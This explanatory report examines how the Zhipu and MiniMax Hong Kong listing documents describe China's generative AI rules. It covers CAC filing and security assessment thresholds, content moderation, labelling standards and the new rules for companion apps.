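# Chinese generative AI regulation as disclosed in the Zhipu and MiniMax listing documents

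## The two listings and the Chinese AI rules they describe

China regulates generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, largely through rules on online content and data. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Its main regulation on generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which took effect on 15 August 2023.

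In January 2026 two Chinese developers of large AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January, according to the *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026) of HKEX, the exchange's operator, and MiniMax followed a day later. A company that lists there has to tell investors which laws govern its business, whether it complies with them and what could go wrong. Both companies' listing documents therefore describe at length the Chinese AI rules they work under. These accounts are useful but easy to misread, because a paraphrase of a law can appear next to a claim about the company's own conduct in the same tone.

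Zhipu's legal name at listing was Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. It has since become Z.AI Co., Ltd., and HKEX changed the stock's short name to match on 17 July 2026.

### What the companies sell, and to whom

Zhipu, founded in 2019, builds the GLM family of models and sells mainly to organisations. By the end of June 2025 it had more than 8,000 institutional customers, including public bodies. Most of its revenue comes from on-premise deployment, where Zhipu installs a model on the customer's own servers instead of offering it as an online service. According to the draft prospectus of 19 December 2025, on-premise deployment made up 84.8% of revenue in the first half of 2025, down from 95.5% in 2022. Cloud services made up the other 15.2%. Customers in mainland China accounted for 88.4% of the on-premise revenue, so about three quarters of Zhipu's revenue in that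 half-year came from models installed for mainland customers.

MiniMax, by contrast, earns its revenue mostly from consumer apps and largely abroad. According to its draft prospectus, consumer products brought in 71.1% of its US$53.4 million revenue in the first nine months of 2025. The remaining 28.9% came from its Open Platform, through which other companies' software calls MiniMax's models, and from other services to businesses. Talkie/Xingye, where users talk to virtual characters, accounted for 35.1% of revenue, and Hailuo AI, which generates images and video, accounted for 32.6%. Talkie/Xingye averaged about 20 million monthly users.

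The difference matters because the Interim Measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public within China, including those offered through a programming interface. They exempt companies and institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. On that wording, a hospital that runs a Zhipu model on its own servers for its own doctors appears to be exempt, as does Talkie, the international version of MiniMax's character app. Xingye, the domestic version, is clearly covered, as are the apps and websites that Zhipu offers to individuals in China. If the hospital opened its model to patients, the measures would probably apply.

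Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much of either business the Interim Measures cover. Zhipu's largest revenue line includes a lot of work that may never reach the public, while even a small public chatbot can be subject to the full set of duties. MiniMax's revenue table combines Talkie and Xingye, so it doesn't show the split between them, which would matter most here.

### Two versions of a document, four kinds of statement

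Hong Kong listing documents exist in two versions that look nearly alike. The first is the post-hearing information pack, a near-final draft with the deal terms blacked out, which the exchange publishes after its hearing on the application. The second is the prospectus, the final document the company uses to offer its shares. Zhipu's pack is dated 19 December 2025. Liu (2025) reported in *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* that MiniMax passed its hearing on 17 December and released its pack on 21 December. Liu calls the pack a "prospectus", a common mistake in press coverage and one reason to check which version a quotation comes from. The two companies' prospectuses followed on 30 and 31 December.

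The pack and the prospectus differ more in legal standing than in text. In an exchange announcement on the same day as the pack, Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) warned that its application did not yet have approval, and that a final listing document would be "the only document investors should rely on". The exchange disclaims responsibility for the contents of both versions, so it does not vouch for what a company writes about its own compliance. The prospectus gives 22 December 2025 as the latest practicable date for checking its facts, and Zhipu does not undertake to update them afterwards.

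Within either version, four kinds of statement deserve different amounts of trust.

The Regulatory Overview chapter summarises the law. MiniMax writes in its pack that service providers "shall add explicit identification" to AI-generated content, but this paraphrases an industry-wide duty and does not show whether Hailuo AI marks its videos.

Statements of fact about the company belong mainly in the Business chapter, and the Summary repeats many of them. They are more useful because they can turn out to be false, and only they let readers compare the company's conduct with the rules. For example, MiniMax states in its pack that it asks Open Platform customers only for basic contact information, such as an email address or a mobile number, and does not require identity documents. The rules on deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for AI generation and editing of media) require providers to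 verify users' real identities, so the statement raises a question about compliance. It doesn't prove a breach, because Chinese mobile operators issue numbers against identity papers, and a number may therefore be enough verification.

Zhipu states in its pack that "no regulatory approval had been required" for its products. This statement appears in a passage on whether Zhipu qualifies for the exchange's special route for technology companies, so it is weak evidence on the separate question of whether a public AI service needed filing under the CAC's procedures.

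The listing documents also report opinions from the PRC legal adviser, the mainland law firm that a company hires to opine on Chinese law. MiniMax used Jingtian & Gongcheng, and the banks behind its offering used Commerce & Finance, according to the offshore law firm Maples Group. Such an opinion carries more weight than a company's own view of the law, since a professional firm has given it, but less than a regulator's decision. It also tends to be conditional. Zhipu's prospectus, for example, reports advice that the true owner could challenge an office lease if the landlord had no right to let the office, without establishing who owns the building. An opinion on AI compliance can likewise rest on facts that the company supplied, and investors read the company's report of the opinion, not the reasoning behind it.

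The warnings in the Risk Factors chapters are the weakest evidence of what the companies do. Zhipu, for example, says it cannot guarantee that authorities will never classify its model platform as critical information infrastructure, a status that brings extra security review. This warning is neither an admission nor a forecast, and both companies preface their warnings by saying they are "not in a position to express a view on the likelihood" of any of them. Companies have good reason to warn too much, because it is harder to sue them over a risk they disclosed than over one they left out.

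The chapter headings are only a rough guide, so the statements have to be sorted sentence by sentence. Right beside that warning about infrastructure, Zhipu states as a fact that no authority had notified it of such a classification. In the Regulatory Overview of its prospectus, Zhipu summarizes the limits on foreign investment in internet services, then declares that its foreign shareholding is "in compliance with a cap of 50%", which is a claim about the company inside a chapter about the law.

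Omissions are even harder to interpret, because a company that tells investors little about its dealings with a regulator may have had little to tell, may have thought the matter immaterial, or may not have felt free to describe it. In February 2023, the Chinese securities regulator and three other bodies issued rules for companies listing outside the mainland. A company must complete set procedures before disclosing anything that involves state secrets, the working secrets of government bodies, or information that could harm national security or the public interest.

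### The rulebook

The table lists the rules that matter most for the two companies, in the order in which they took effect.

| Rule | Issued by | Issued | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | 7 Nov 2016 | 1 June 2017 | Security duties of network operators, including most online services |
| Data Security Law | Same | 10 June 2021 | 1 Sept 2021 | Handling of data of all kinds |
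| Personal Information Protection Law | Same | 20 Aug 2021 | 1 Nov 2021 | Handling of data about individuals |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | CAC and three other departments | 31 Dec 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Algorithms that rank, recommend or generate content |
| Deep synthesis provisions | CAC and two other departments | 25 Nov 2022 | 10 Jan 2023 | AI-generated or AI-edited media |
| Interim Measures | CAC and six other departments | 10 July 2023 | 15 Aug 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in China |
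| Network data security regulation | State Council | 24 Sept 2024 | 1 Jan 2025 | Detailed rules under the data laws |
| Labelling measures | CAC and three other departments | 7 March 2025 | 1 Sept 2025 | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content |

In China, three general laws from the national legislature govern data in every industry, and a regulation from the State Council (the central government's cabinet) fills in the detail. The list includes no single AI statute, and the rules specific to AI rank a level lower and come from the CAC and partner ministries.

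The four CAC texts build on one another. The 2022 provisions came first and cover five families of algorithm, from search filtering to order dispatching, with "generation and synthesis" as one of the five. They require companies to review their models regularly and forbid designs that lead users into addiction or overspending, which is a concern for an app like Xingye. They also let users switch off personalised recommendations. The deep synthesis provisions added requirements for identity checks and labels, and they apply to "technical supporters" as well as the companies that run a service. The Interim Measures then added duties on training data and on how providers respond when their models produce illegal content. They refer providers to the 2022 provisions for algorithm filing (entering an algorithm in the CAC's register) and to the deep synthesis provisions for labels. The 2025 labelling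 measures apply to services that fall under any of the other three texts.

The first three of these texts all use the phrase "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Only services that meet this description have to go through security assessment and filing. Much of what Zhipu and MiniMax had to do before a public launch depended on that test.

Because the rules refer to one another, one product can come under several at once. If a user in China asks an app for a video, the algorithm provisions, the deep synthesis provisions, the Interim Measures, the labelling measures and the data laws can all apply to the same clip. The number of rules a company names is therefore a weak measure of how heavily China regulates it, although the press has tried to use it as one.

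### The general warnings

Zhipu's prospectus has a separate warning about AI regulation, under the heading that the industry "is subject to evolving and extensive regulation in China". The same warning is one of twelve major risks listed in the Summary of its pack. After describing the duties in the Interim Measures, Zhipu writes that the CAC and other agencies may issue further rules or detailed interpretations, and that it cannot promise that its compliance measures are "always considered sufficient". A nearby warning about licences is more specific about penalties, listing confiscation of revenue from the activity concerned, fines, and an order to stop or restrict operations.

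Zhipu's prospectus lists eleven rules across two warnings, but only three are strictly AI regulations. The warning on AI regulation lists those three, which are the Interim Measures, the algorithm recommendation provisions and the deep synthesis provisions. The next warning, on cybersecurity and data, lists the other eight, including the three general laws in the table and two sets of rules on sending data abroad. The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations* gives the number as six, and may have reached it by adding the three general laws to the three AI rules. The article also gives HK$4.3 billion as Zhipu's valuation, but that is roughly what the share sale raised (37.4 million shares at HK$116.20).

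The phrase "compliance burden" also comes from the outlet. Zhipu warns that it could face "substantial expenses" and "increased compliance costs", but gives no figure in either warning. These pages also don't state what Chinese AI regulation costs Zhipu in a year.

Zhipu's warning on AI regulation omits the labelling measures, although they had been in force for almost four months when the prospectus came out. The omission probably matters little to an investor, because Zhipu introduces its list with "for example" and refers readers to the Regulatory Overview for the rest. This wording suggests that Zhipu wrote the warning to illustrate a changing field, so it is unsuitable as a checklist.

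In the warnings that open its Risk Factors, MiniMax, by contrast, discusses regulation under headings about other subjects, such as the misuse of its models. It cautions that users may create "illegal, obscene or incendiary" content, and that authorities may then require it to "discontinue or restrict certain features, functions, or products". A warning about its short operating history lists adapting to an "evolving regulatory environment" among eleven challenges. These passages refer to applicable laws and competent authorities without naming a country, and the most specific legal threat among them is an American copyright suit. These priorities are reasonable for a company with users in more than 200 countries and regions. The pack covers the Chinese rules at length in its Regulatory Overview.

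Zhipu warns about specific rules that the regulator may tighten, while MiniMax warns about what millions of users might do with its products and how the regulator might respond. For Xingye and Hailuo AI, user behavior may well be the more pressing risk, since a single widely shared clip can draw official attention faster than a new regulation can take effect.

Zhipu may have to describe the Chinese AI rules again, because on 1 June 2026 its board proposed a second listing, on the Shanghai exchange's Sci-Tech Board for technology companies (the STAR Market). Under the terms in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), Zhipu would issue new shares equal to between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company to fund projects worth 15 billion yuan, or US$2.2 billion by the conversion in Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel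 AI Expansion* (2026). Of that sum, 12 billion yuan would go to foundation models. The plan needed approval from shareholders, the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator, and Zhipu cautioned that it might not go ahead. Zhipu also proposed Beijing Tian Yuan, a mainland law firm, as its PRC legal adviser. A Shanghai prospectus would include a new legal opinion and facts checked well after December 2025, for investors who are subject to the same rules.

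## Filing and security assessment before a public launch

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to clear it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) first. The CAC's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms under the 2022 algorithm provisions.

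The CAC's draft of 11 April 2023 was stricter than the final text. It covered the development of generative AI products as well as their use and required an assessment before any public launch. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final text showed "greater tolerance for immature generative AI services". Article 17 as adopted does not contain the word "before", but the CAC still expects clearance before launch.

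The key phrase in Article 17 comes from rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018. Those rules list forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to act. The CAC has put hundreds of ordinary chatbots and writing tools through the procedure, even though a chatbot that answers one person in private fits the list poorly, so a company would be unwise to rely on a narrow reading.

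### Three procedures with similar names

Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and algorithm filing. Generative AI service filing, which the industry often calls model filing, grew out of how the CAC handles the assessment. Registration came later as a shorter route for apps built on someone else's cleared model.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
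| Who | Providers whose algorithms meet the public opinion test, and technical supporters of deep synthesis services | Providers of public generative AI services that meet the same test | Companies whose app calls a model that another company has filed |
| When | Within 10 working days of starting the service | Before public launch | Before public launch |
| Where | The CAC's online register | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | The provincial CAC office |
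| What the company submits | Algorithm type, field of use, self-assessment report, text for publication | Application form, security assessment, user agreement, data annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Details of the app and of the filed model behind it |
| What the public sees | Algorithm, company, purpose and filing number | Model or service, company, location and filing date | App, company and usually the model used |

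An algorithm filing number doesn't show that a chatbot has passed a security assessment. A company can have filing numbers for a recommendation feed and a speech generator and still lack clearance for a new public service.

By the end of 2024 the CAC had cleared 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered 105 applications. Since April 2024 the CAC has also told providers of live apps to display the name and filing number of the model each app uses, which lets outsiders trace an app to its model.

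Chinese administrative law distinguishes a filing from a licence, which may explain how Zhipu could state in its listing documents that its products had required "no regulatory approval" while one of them was on the CAC's list. In practice the difference is small, because the authorities examine the service and can withhold the filing number until they are satisfied.

### What the assessment tests

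The Interim Measures don't define a safe model. China's cybersecurity standards committee first gave the details in TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. It keeps the main structure and thresholds of the 2024 document. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which isn't binding by itself, but companies follow it because the regulator expects an assessment in this form.

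Both texts sort the risks into 31 types under five headings. Eight types concern "core socialist values", among them inciting subversion of state power, promoting separatism and spreading obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations (such as infringing intellectual property), harm to other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine.

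The assessment starts with the training data. The provider samples each source before collecting from it and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Once the data is assembled, reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Keyword filters or classifiers also check at least 10% of the whole set, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

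Next, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. The provider repeats the test with keyword checks and with a classifier, and the same 90% threshold applies.

This threshold allows up to one unacceptable answer in ten, but the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. Chance also affects results near the threshold. If the questions are independent random draws, a model that gives unacceptable answers 9% of the time would fail a 1,000-question test about once in eight attempts, and one that does so 11% of the time would pass about once in six.

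The last set of tests concerns refusals. The provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and samples at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. Without the second test, a provider could pass by making the model decline every question about politics.

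The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. It therefore writes many of the questions and may also grade the answers. This is an obvious weakness, and the authorities' own testing is the main check on it. The pass rates concern what the model writes, and none of these thresholds measures the dangers that Western AI laboratories usually have in mind, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon or acting against its operator's instructions.

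### What Zhipu and MiniMax have on record

The CAC cleared both companies in its first group at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. The group also included Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime and two state-backed research institutes. Zhipu opened its chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, to the public on 31 August. The CAC published its first national list, with 117 services, in April 2024. Zhipu's entry is for ChatGLM, the model behind Zhipu Qingyan, and MiniMax's is for ABAB.

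ABAB was MiniMax's early family of text models. MiniMax's list of milestones dates the first version to April 2022 and a later one, abab5.5, to May 2023. According to the same list, the international app, Talkie, launched in June 2023, before the Interim Measures applied. The Chinese app, Xingye, launched in September, within weeks of ABAB's clearance. This is the order one would expect if MiniMax waited for permission in China, but the dates alone don't prove that it did.

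The 2023 clearances are weak evidence that either company's current products have been cleared. MiniMax launched the Hailuo AI platform and its first video model in August 2024, a year after the ABAB filing, and has since replaced its text models several times. Zhipu has also released new generations of GLM. A provider has to update its algorithm filing when the filed details change, but the Interim Measures don't specify how different a new model must be before it needs a fresh assessment. To check clearance, an investor would have to match each current product in China to a current entry on the lists.

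MiniMax's Regulatory Overview mentions filing and security assessment in its paragraphs on both the algorithm and the deep synthesis provisions. Its paragraph on the Interim Measures covers scope, training data, minors, labels and complaints but omits Article 17, so a reader of that paragraph wouldn't learn that a generative AI service needs its own clearance. Because the duties overlap, the omission doesn't misstate what MiniMax has to do.

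In a warning about copyright, MiniMax reports its PRC legal adviser's opinion that the company and its Chinese operations are subject to a list of Chinese laws, including the Interim Measures. MiniMax therefore clearly accepts that the measures apply to it, but the opinion does not establish that any particular product has the right filing.

### Four cases

Zhipu Qingyan is the simplest case because it is a chatbot open to anyone in mainland China, so Article 2 covers it. Zhipu filed, and the CAC has treated comparable chatbots as subject to filing, although one could argue about whether a private conversation has "public opinion attributes".

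If Zhipu installs a model on a bank's servers and only the bank's staff use it, the bank appears to be exempt under Article 2. Zhipu's position is slightly less certain, because the measures also cover programming interfaces and lawyers differ on whether business customers can count as "the public". The argument for exemption is stronger when Zhipu supplies on-premise software to one client than when it offers an interface to any developer who signs up. If the bank then puts the model into its customer app, the app needs clearance, and Zhipu may acquire duties as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions.

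As worded, Article 2 limits the Interim Measures by territory, so they cover Xingye but not Talkie, even if the two apps share a model. The older algorithm and deep synthesis provisions are less clear. They apply to the use of those technologies "within the territory" to provide internet information services, and they don't mention where the users are. If staff and servers in Shanghai ran Talkie, a lawyer could argue that those provisions cover it. Reading them as protecting only users in China seems to fit their purpose better, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

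Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case. Both companies release them. If another firm builds one into its own public app in China, that firm is the provider and has to deal with the CAC, but it is much less clear which procedure the firm needs. Registration is for apps that directly call the capabilities of a filed model, through an interface "or other means". A firm that runs an unmodified copy of a filed model on its own servers can plausibly use this route. A firm that has retrained the model on its own data has changed what the CAC assessed, so the cautious course is a full filing. TC260-003 also called for providers that build on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one, which gives Chinese developers a commercial reason to file models they mainly give away.

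The text doesn't settle whether publishing the weights is itself a service to the public. It probably isn't, because the developer generates nothing for anyone by posting a file. A developer that also hosts a free demonstration for users in China is offering a service.

Models that run on a phone or in a car raise a similar problem. Whether Article 2 applies depends on who receives the service, not where the computation happens, so a phone maker can't safely assume that a consumer assistant is exempt because it works offline. A model compressed to fit on a phone may also behave differently from the filed original, which makes the short route harder to justify.

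### Penalties for not filing

The formal penalties are light. In Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an unofficial English translation of the Interim Measures, Article 1 lists the laws they are based on, including the three general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Article 21 applies the penalties in such laws to violations. Where those laws provide none, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC dropped a fine that was in the April 2023 draft. Under the 2022 provisions, a company that fails to file an algorithm can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

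Such a fine is trivial for companies of this size, so the main threat is suspension. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and products that had skipped filing or registration were among its first targets. By June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products for these and other violations.

The penalties in Zhipu's warning about licences, which are confiscated revenue, fines and orders to stop operating, are harsher than the default penalties in the Interim Measures. The warning covers licences in general, so it is a poor guide to the penalties for a missed AI filing.

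MiniMax describes the risk less precisely, and its headings can be misleading. One refers to "developing domestic and foreign laws and regulations on AI", but the text below it covers sanctions, export controls and American limits on investment in China. Another mentions "approval, filing or other requirements", but this refers to the filing that the securities regulator requires for an overseas listing. Most mentions of "filing" in the chapter concern procedures other than AI clearance. MiniMax comes closest to describing the consequence of a failed AI clearance in a general warning that authorities may make it withdraw features or products because of what users create.

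### New duties around the time of the listings

On 27 December 2025, four days before MiniMax issued its prospectus, the CAC published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional relationships with users. The draft called for a further security assessment when a provider launches such a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Xingye is this kind of service. Talkie and Xingye together averaged about 20 million monthly users, so Xingye would cross the monthly threshold if it had 0.5% of those users.

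Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, a week before Zhipu's shares began trading. They added AI to the law for the first time, with provisions supporting research and calling for ethical rules and closer monitoring of risk. They also raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan. Because the Interim Measures refer violations to this law first, a serious breach could now bring a larger fine, although the amendments don't create a specific fine for failing to file a model.

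Ethics review is a separate duty and starts earlier, at the research stage. National measures in force since December 2023 require organisations to set up an ethics committee if they work in sensitive fields, including AI. They also require outside experts to re-examine certain projects after the committee has approved them. These projects include the development of models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, a criterion that closely resembles the test in Article 17. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures that adapted this system to AI, with local service centres for organisations that can't run their own committee.

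The timing of ethics review matters more for Zhipu than for a company that only makes apps. The exemption in Article 2 depends on whether the public can use the finished service, so a model that Zhipu develops solely for on-premise deployment could fall outside service filing. The model could still need an ethics committee's approval, because ethics review depends on the risks of the research.

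## Content controls and labels on AI-generated material

A provider's duties continue after the CAC has cleared its service. Article 9 of the Interim Measures gives the provider the responsibility of a producer of online content. China's general content rules prohibit producers from creating illegal content, whereas platforms that host other people's posts mainly have to find and remove it. A chatbot provider can't avoid the producer's responsibility by arguing that the user wrote the prompt.

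Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal output to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report to the authorities. The April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce similar content again. The final text sets no deadline, which helps providers because retraining may not fully work and takes longer than adding a filter, which can block a phrase within minutes.

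If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict or cut off their access, keep the records and report the matter. It must also run a complaints channel with published procedures and response times (Article 15), and take steps to stop minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to the service (Article 10). MiniMax summarises most of this accurately in its Regulatory Overview, but it mentions reports to the authorities only for misuse by users. Article 14 also requires them for illegal content that the model produces.

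Regulators enforce these duties against small operators. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in December that the internet regulator in Chongqing had penalised an AI platform whose chat function produced prohibited material. The operator had not set up the required moderation system. The regulator gave it a deadline to fix the problems and formally warned the responsible staff. The penalty seems to have been based more on the missing system than on any single bad answer, which fits a rule that requires providers to act once they discover illegal content.

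### Visible and hidden labels

From January 2023 the deep synthesis provisions required a conspicuous mark on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, but they left the format largely open. The labelling measures of 2025 and a national standard, GB 45438-2025, have specified the format since both took effect on 1 September 2025 (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). The standard is binding, so its number lacks the "T" that marks recommended standards such as the one for security assessments.

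People can see or hear an explicit label. It must include "AI" or the Chinese term for it, together with "generated" or "synthesised", and its position depends on the type of content.

| Content | Explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | A notice at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or beside the text in the interface |
| Audio | A spoken notice or a sound pattern in the recording, or a notice in the interface. The pattern is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
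| Image | A notice at an edge or corner, with characters at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side |
| Video | A notice on the opening picture for at least two seconds, with the same minimum size, and another around the player |
| Virtual scene | A notice on the opening screen |

The implicit label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. A field named "AIGC" records whether the content is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated. It also holds the name or code of the company that generated the content and that company's reference number for it. The field has space for the same details from the platform that later distributes the file, and reserved space for data that helps detect tampering.

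A screenshot or a change of format can erase metadata. The measures encourage providers to embed a digital watermark in the content, which is harder to remove, but don't require one. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued six practice guidelines in August 2025, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). They cover metadata for each file type, how to protect it, and how to detect AI-generated material.

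App stores must also verify an AI app's labelling materials, and providers must explain their labels in the user agreement, according to Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Watch Series Greater China* (2025). Huawei has added a review of AI filings and labels to its app store, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Providers must also submit their labelling materials when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment. Zhipu's and MiniMax's 2023 clearances predate these rules, so they don't show that either company's labels meet the current format.

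### One video, from prompt to repost

When a user in mainland China generates a video with Hailuo AI, MiniMax must label it as AI-generated both around the player and on the opening frame. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel video, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels tall. MiniMax also writes into the metadata that the video is AI-generated, along with its own name or code and a reference number.

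If the user downloads the clip, the file must keep both the visible label and the metadata label. If the user asks for a copy without the visible label, Article 9 of the labelling measures allows MiniMax to supply one, provided its user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling. MiniMax must keep a record of who received the copy, and retain it for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata label stays in the file.

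A user who uploads an AI-generated clip to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, must declare that AI made it. Douyin must check the clip's metadata for an implicit label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the clip is AI-generated and adds its own name and reference number to the file.

If the user uploads a screen recording, the original metadata is lost and Douyin has less evidence of where the clip came from. If the user declares the clip as AI-generated, Douyin labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but Douyin detects the visible notice or other traces of generation, it labels the clip as suspected AI content. A clip with no metadata, declaration or detectable trace will probably be posted without a label. The user has then broken the rules, but it is much harder to say that Douyin has.

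The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The ban deters companies from selling label removers more than it deters individuals from using a phone's screen recorder to get around labels.

### MiniMax's watermark and its moderation

MiniMax writes in its risk chapter that users' outputs include text, video, audio and images, "some of which may feature our proprietary watermarks". A proprietary watermark is usually a logo showing whose product made a clip, though an investor could easily mistake this sentence for a statement about labelling. The name "Hailuo AI" on a video contains the letters "AI" but doesn't make clear that the video is generated. Even a watermark with the right words could be too small or missing from the opening frame, and a visible mark isn't evidence of what the metadata contains.

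The words "some" and "may" also allow for outputs with no watermark. These wouldn't necessarily breach Chinese rules, because much of MiniMax's business is abroad, where the Chinese labelling duty doesn't apply, and users in China can lawfully ask for an unmarked copy. To judge compliance, an investor would need to know what labels Hailuo AI's Chinese service adds to files by default.

In the same passage, MiniMax warns that it has measures to identify and restrict prohibited content but "cannot guarantee that all generated content will be identified or restricted" in time. It lists content that internet companies may not display, including content that "impairs the national dignity of certain countries". Chinese internet companies have long used nearly the same sentence in their listing documents to describe Chinese law, with "China" in place of "certain countries". MiniMax's wording suits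 a company with users around the world, but it makes a Chinese content rule look like a general one.

MiniMax describes its moderation in much more detail, in the Business chapter of its prospectus, which saranormous has reposted online. The company filters harmful material out of its training data and trains its models to refuse harmful requests, partly by pairing prompts about illegal acts with refusals. Once a model is live, classifiers scan what users type and block or redirect harmful requests, and MiniMax also screens the outputs. Automated checks come first and human reviewers handle cases that need judgement, with the help of a regularly updated database of illegal and harmful samples. MiniMax also buys moderation services from outside suppliers, who charge by the amount of content they review.

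Several of these statements correspond to duties in the Interim Measures. MiniMax says it has complaint channels with "defined response timelines", which is close to what Article 15 requires. It also says it uses performance data and user feedback to improve its classifiers, which is relevant to the duty to correct problems. The escalation it describes ends with its own safety team, but the Interim Measures also require reports to the authorities. The account is about harmful content, so it doesn't show whether MiniMax's labels comply.

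MiniMax's directors consider the safeguards "adequate and effective". This is a stronger statement than a risk warning because the directors are responsible for the prospectus, but they are judging their own company. They cite its monitoring tools, defined standards, escalation path and process for improvement, all of which concern the system's design. MiniMax says it regularly analyses the rate of inappropriate outputs. That rate would be better evidence, but the directors don't cite it.

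### Zhipu's labels

Zhipu's general warning that regulators may not always consider its compliance measures sufficient does not describe what its users see on screen. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) named Zhipu among the companies that had put compliance measures in place by early September 2025. Across the group, these included watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools. This suggests that Zhipu acted on time, but it does not show which of these measures Zhipu adopted or whether they meet the standard.

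Labels are also less reliable for text, the main output of a chatbot like Zhipu Qingyan, than for video, because a video file initially carries both a visible and a hidden label. A notice in the chat window can satisfy the rule while the user is reading there. But when the user copies a paragraph into a message, the notice isn't copied with it, and plain text has no metadata to carry a hidden label.

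Much of Zhipu's on-premise work probably falls outside the labelling measures, which apply no more widely than the three earlier AI rules. The measures are harder to apply when Zhipu sells access through an API. Zhipu then returns text or a file but doesn't control the screen on which the public sees it, so in practice the customer has to display some of the explicit labels. For these sales, Zhipu's contracts with customers would be better evidence of labelling than its own apps.

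### Companion apps

A conversation on Xingye can be legal and clearly marked as AI and still harm the user, so neither filters nor labels fully address the risk. MiniMax warns that misuse of its products may promote self-harm or suicide, or create "undue emotional dependence, particularly among minors or other vulnerable persons". It also notes lawsuits against certain AI companies alleging that their chatbots contributed to users' self-harm or suicide. The claims it lists, such as wrongful death and failure to warn, are typical of American lawsuits.

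In the Business chapter, MiniMax says it grades risks at the design stage, with particular attention to mental health and self-harm, and passes high-risk conversations to its safety team. Apple removed an earlier version of Talkie from its App Store in some jurisdictions for about two months starting in December 2024. The removal was a private decision by Apple, and MiniMax disclosed it along with its own moderation changes.

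China issued its specific rules for such apps after the listing. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments finalised the December 2025 draft as interim measures on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, shows that Article 2 limits the measures to services that provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. They therefore appear to cover Xingye but not Talkie.

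Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the requirements. According to Merits & Tree, providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine. They may not design a service to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They also may not exploit a user's age or illness to induce unreasonable spending, or reduce their liability by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

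For Xingye, the ban on designing for dependence may be the hardest of these to comply with. Talkie/Xingye earns money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which tend to grow with the time users spend in the app. MiniMax told investors that it would develop its products "with a focus on improving engagement". A character that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them the next evening could plausibly produce both engagement and dependence. The regulator will have to decide how to distinguish the two, and until then MiniMax will have to guess which designs are allowed.

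The protections for minors depend on providers knowing which users are minors. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 12, on agreements with users, as a user identification requirement. MiniMax may therefore need to know more about Xingye's users than it would about users of an ordinary chatbot.

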